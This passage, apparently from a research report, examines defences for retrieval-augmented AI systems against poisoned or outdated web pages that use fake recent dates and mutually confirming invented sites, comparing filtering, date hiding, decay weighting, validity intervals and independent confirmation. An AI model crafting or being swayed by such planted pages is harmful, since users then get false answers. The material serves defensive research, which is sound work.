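Filtering clearly worked best for these two models, although both still did worse than with the correct evidence alone (about 70%). With visible sources, it gave GPT-5.4-mini 21 more correct answers out of 144. Part of this gain may come from the instruction to remove untrustworthy information, which the prompt for direct answers lacked. The obviously suspicious web addresses probably helped too, since the gain fell to 13 answers when the researchers hid them.

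Filtering slightly reduced GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy when the prompt contained no republished or fabricated pages, perhaps because the model removed some useful evidence. Accuracy fell from 64.6% to 62.5% when the only misleading pages were outdated ones, and from 55.6% to 52.8% when they also included pages that answered a slightly different question. These losses amount to only three or four questions, so they could also be due to chance. Still, a defence used for every search should be tested on ordinary searches as well as attacks.

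The filtering results for a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, are inconsistent. It answered 34.8% of questions correctly without filtering. With filtering, the main results give 19.8%, which would be a large drop, but an appendix gives 41.4%, which would be an improvement. The scores for the separate question collections suggest that both figures represent 24 correct answers, divided by 121 questions in one case and 58 in the other. The 34.8% fits 32 correct answers out of 92. Filtering therefore seems to have produced fewer correct answers, but the denominators differ too much to tell how it changed accuracy. Reranking lowered this model's score from 34.8% to 30.8% when sources were visible.

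Structured evidence may have produced poor results because the records lacked dates and sources. Hu and colleagues describe records that include each document's available date and source, but the extraction prompt they print asks for neither. The model may therefore have compared the answers without the suspicious web addresses that could have exposed the false pages. Keeping this information might improve the results.

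### Other ways to limit the influence of dates

The table compares four further options, which a system could also combine.

| Option | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding dates | Software that removes dates before the reader sees the passages | The reader loses a useful clue about facts that change, while update wording may remain |
| Weighting dates by how fast the fact changes | An estimate of how long the answer usually lasts | The estimate is wrong, or a false page concerns a fact that changes quickly |
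| Supplying validity intervals | A reliable record of when each claim became true and stopped being true | The record is missing, late or false |
| Requiring independent confirmation | At least two sources that did not copy each other | A genuine update has only one source, or planted pages look independent |

#### Hiding dates

Removing a date is more reliable than telling a model to ignore it. In tests by Oh and colleagues, telling models to ignore collection dates barely helped. A system that doesn't need collection dates can leave them out of the prompt and keep dates that may be informative, such as the publication date.

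Hiding every date is riskier, because dates are often the best clue to which pages are outdated. It also leaves phrases such as "no longer" and "the latest data" in the text. If the reader can't check the dates, a planted passage with the claim that the right answer is outdated could become more persuasive.

Results from Ahmed and colleagues suggest that hiding dates from models could either raise or lower the share of poisoned answers, though the researchers did not design the comparison to test this. When dates were missing, the share in law rose by 3 points for Qwen and 5 for GPT-4o, while in medicine it fell by about 1 and 13 points, respectively. Ordinary search ignores dates, so the most likely reason for these changes is that the models had seen the dates in the passages.

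#### Weighting dates by how fast the fact changes

In the worked example, the value assigned to a passage's date halves with each year of age, whatever the question. A better formula would replace this halving with exp(−age/T), the chance that the fact has not changed since the passage appeared, where T is again the average time between changes.

For a fact that changes about every 25 years, the three-year-old true passage now scores 0.86 and the false passage dated today scores 0.83, so the true one ranks higher. For a fact that changes every year, the true passage scores only 0.61 and ranks below the false one. With these relevance scores, the true passage ranks higher if the fact changes less than about once every 11 years. Slow-changing facts are therefore much harder to attack with a recent date, but fast-changing ones remain exposed. If a fact cannot change, every passage gets the same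 date score, so only relevance affects the ranking.

Slow-changing facts eventually change, and then this formula can favour the outdated passage. If an institution replaces a director who has served for 30 years, the first page with the new name may rank below a more relevant page with the old name. The reranker should therefore send both pages to the reader.

The system also has to estimate T, and the models Piryani and colleagues tested did this poorly. Roughly sorting facts into those that change within months, those that change over years and those that never change may be more realistic than estimating a precise value for each question.

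#### Supplying validity intervals

A validity interval records the period when a claim is true, which a publication date can only suggest. In the museum example, the interval for the profile naming Ines Duarte ends in June 2024. If a system stores this end date with the claim, republishing the profile in September 2026 does not extend the interval.

Large models can apply a stated end date, as the 50-reversal test by Ahmed and colleagues showed, but smaller ones often fail. Ordinary software can apply the date before the passage reaches the model, since this only requires checking whether the question date falls within the stated interval.

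The system first has to store more than one kind of date. Yousuf, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, worked with annual reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Their records have separate fields for the end of the reporting period and the filing date. In one example, the period ends on 31 December 2023 and the filing date is 31 January 2024. To answer a question about the company's position at the end of 2023, a system should use the period's end date, even though the filing date looks more like a publication date.

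Yousuf and colleagues tested whether metadata such as the company name and year helped a search find the right passage. They used 120 questions, half general and half more detailed. With an OpenAI embedding model and no metadata, the top five results included a supporting passage for 33.3% of the general questions. Adding the metadata as text before each passage raised this to 55.0%, and embedding the text and metadata separately, then adding the two embeddings, raised it to 63.3%. For the more detailed questions, the share rose from 31.7% without metadata to 65.0% with the first method and 60.0% with the second.

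These questions named a company and year, so the metadata matched them directly. A question about who holds an office "now" contains no year to match. The study did not test end dates, but it does show that metadata can help a search distinguish passages with nearly identical wording. Such passages are common when a collection contains both an old and a new version of the same rule.

Validity intervals are especially hard to maintain because the end date is often unknown when a claim first appears. If the metadata are part of the passage text, the system has to encode the passage again whenever they change. Encoding the metadata separately takes less computation because the system can reuse the text's existing embedding. Storing the interval in ordinary database fields may be simpler still, since comparing dates does not require an embedding model.

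Someone also has to enter the correct end date, because models may rely on a wrong record instead of the documents, as the judges tested by Shah and colleagues often did. An empty end date may mean that the claim still holds, or that nobody has checked since it changed. Recording the date of the last check would help to distinguish these cases. The interval should come from a trusted register or the organisation responsible for the rule, because an attacker can write "valid until 2030" on a page as easily as a false publication date.

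#### Requiring independent confirmation

A system could wait for a second source to confirm an update before accepting it. The odds calculation used earlier shows how much this can help. Suppose an older page correctly named an office holder when it was published, there is a 4% chance that the office has since changed hands, and newer pages are wrong 5% of the time. If one newer page names someone else, the new name has about a 44% chance of being right. If two independent pages give the same new name, the chance is at least 94%. If the second page copied the first, the chance stays at about 44%.

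The benefit therefore depends on finding independent sources, and counting websites is not enough. In TREK, for example, false pages from different invented sites could confirm one another. Looking for shared wording, common ownership or a common original source would catch some copies, and first-seen dates can suggest which page came first, but an attacker can still rewrite the same claim for each site.

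Like a majority vote, the rule can reject genuine updates, since a small organisation's own website may be the only source for months. Some updates do not need a second source. For example, a court's published ruling is enough to establish what the court decided, provided that the system has obtained the genuine ruling. Exempting such sources would avoid needless delay, but the system would have to verify who published the document.

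For other updates, the model could give the older answer, mention that one recent page contradicts it, and include the dates and sources of both. This would be less convenient than a single answer, but the user would know that the fact may have changed.
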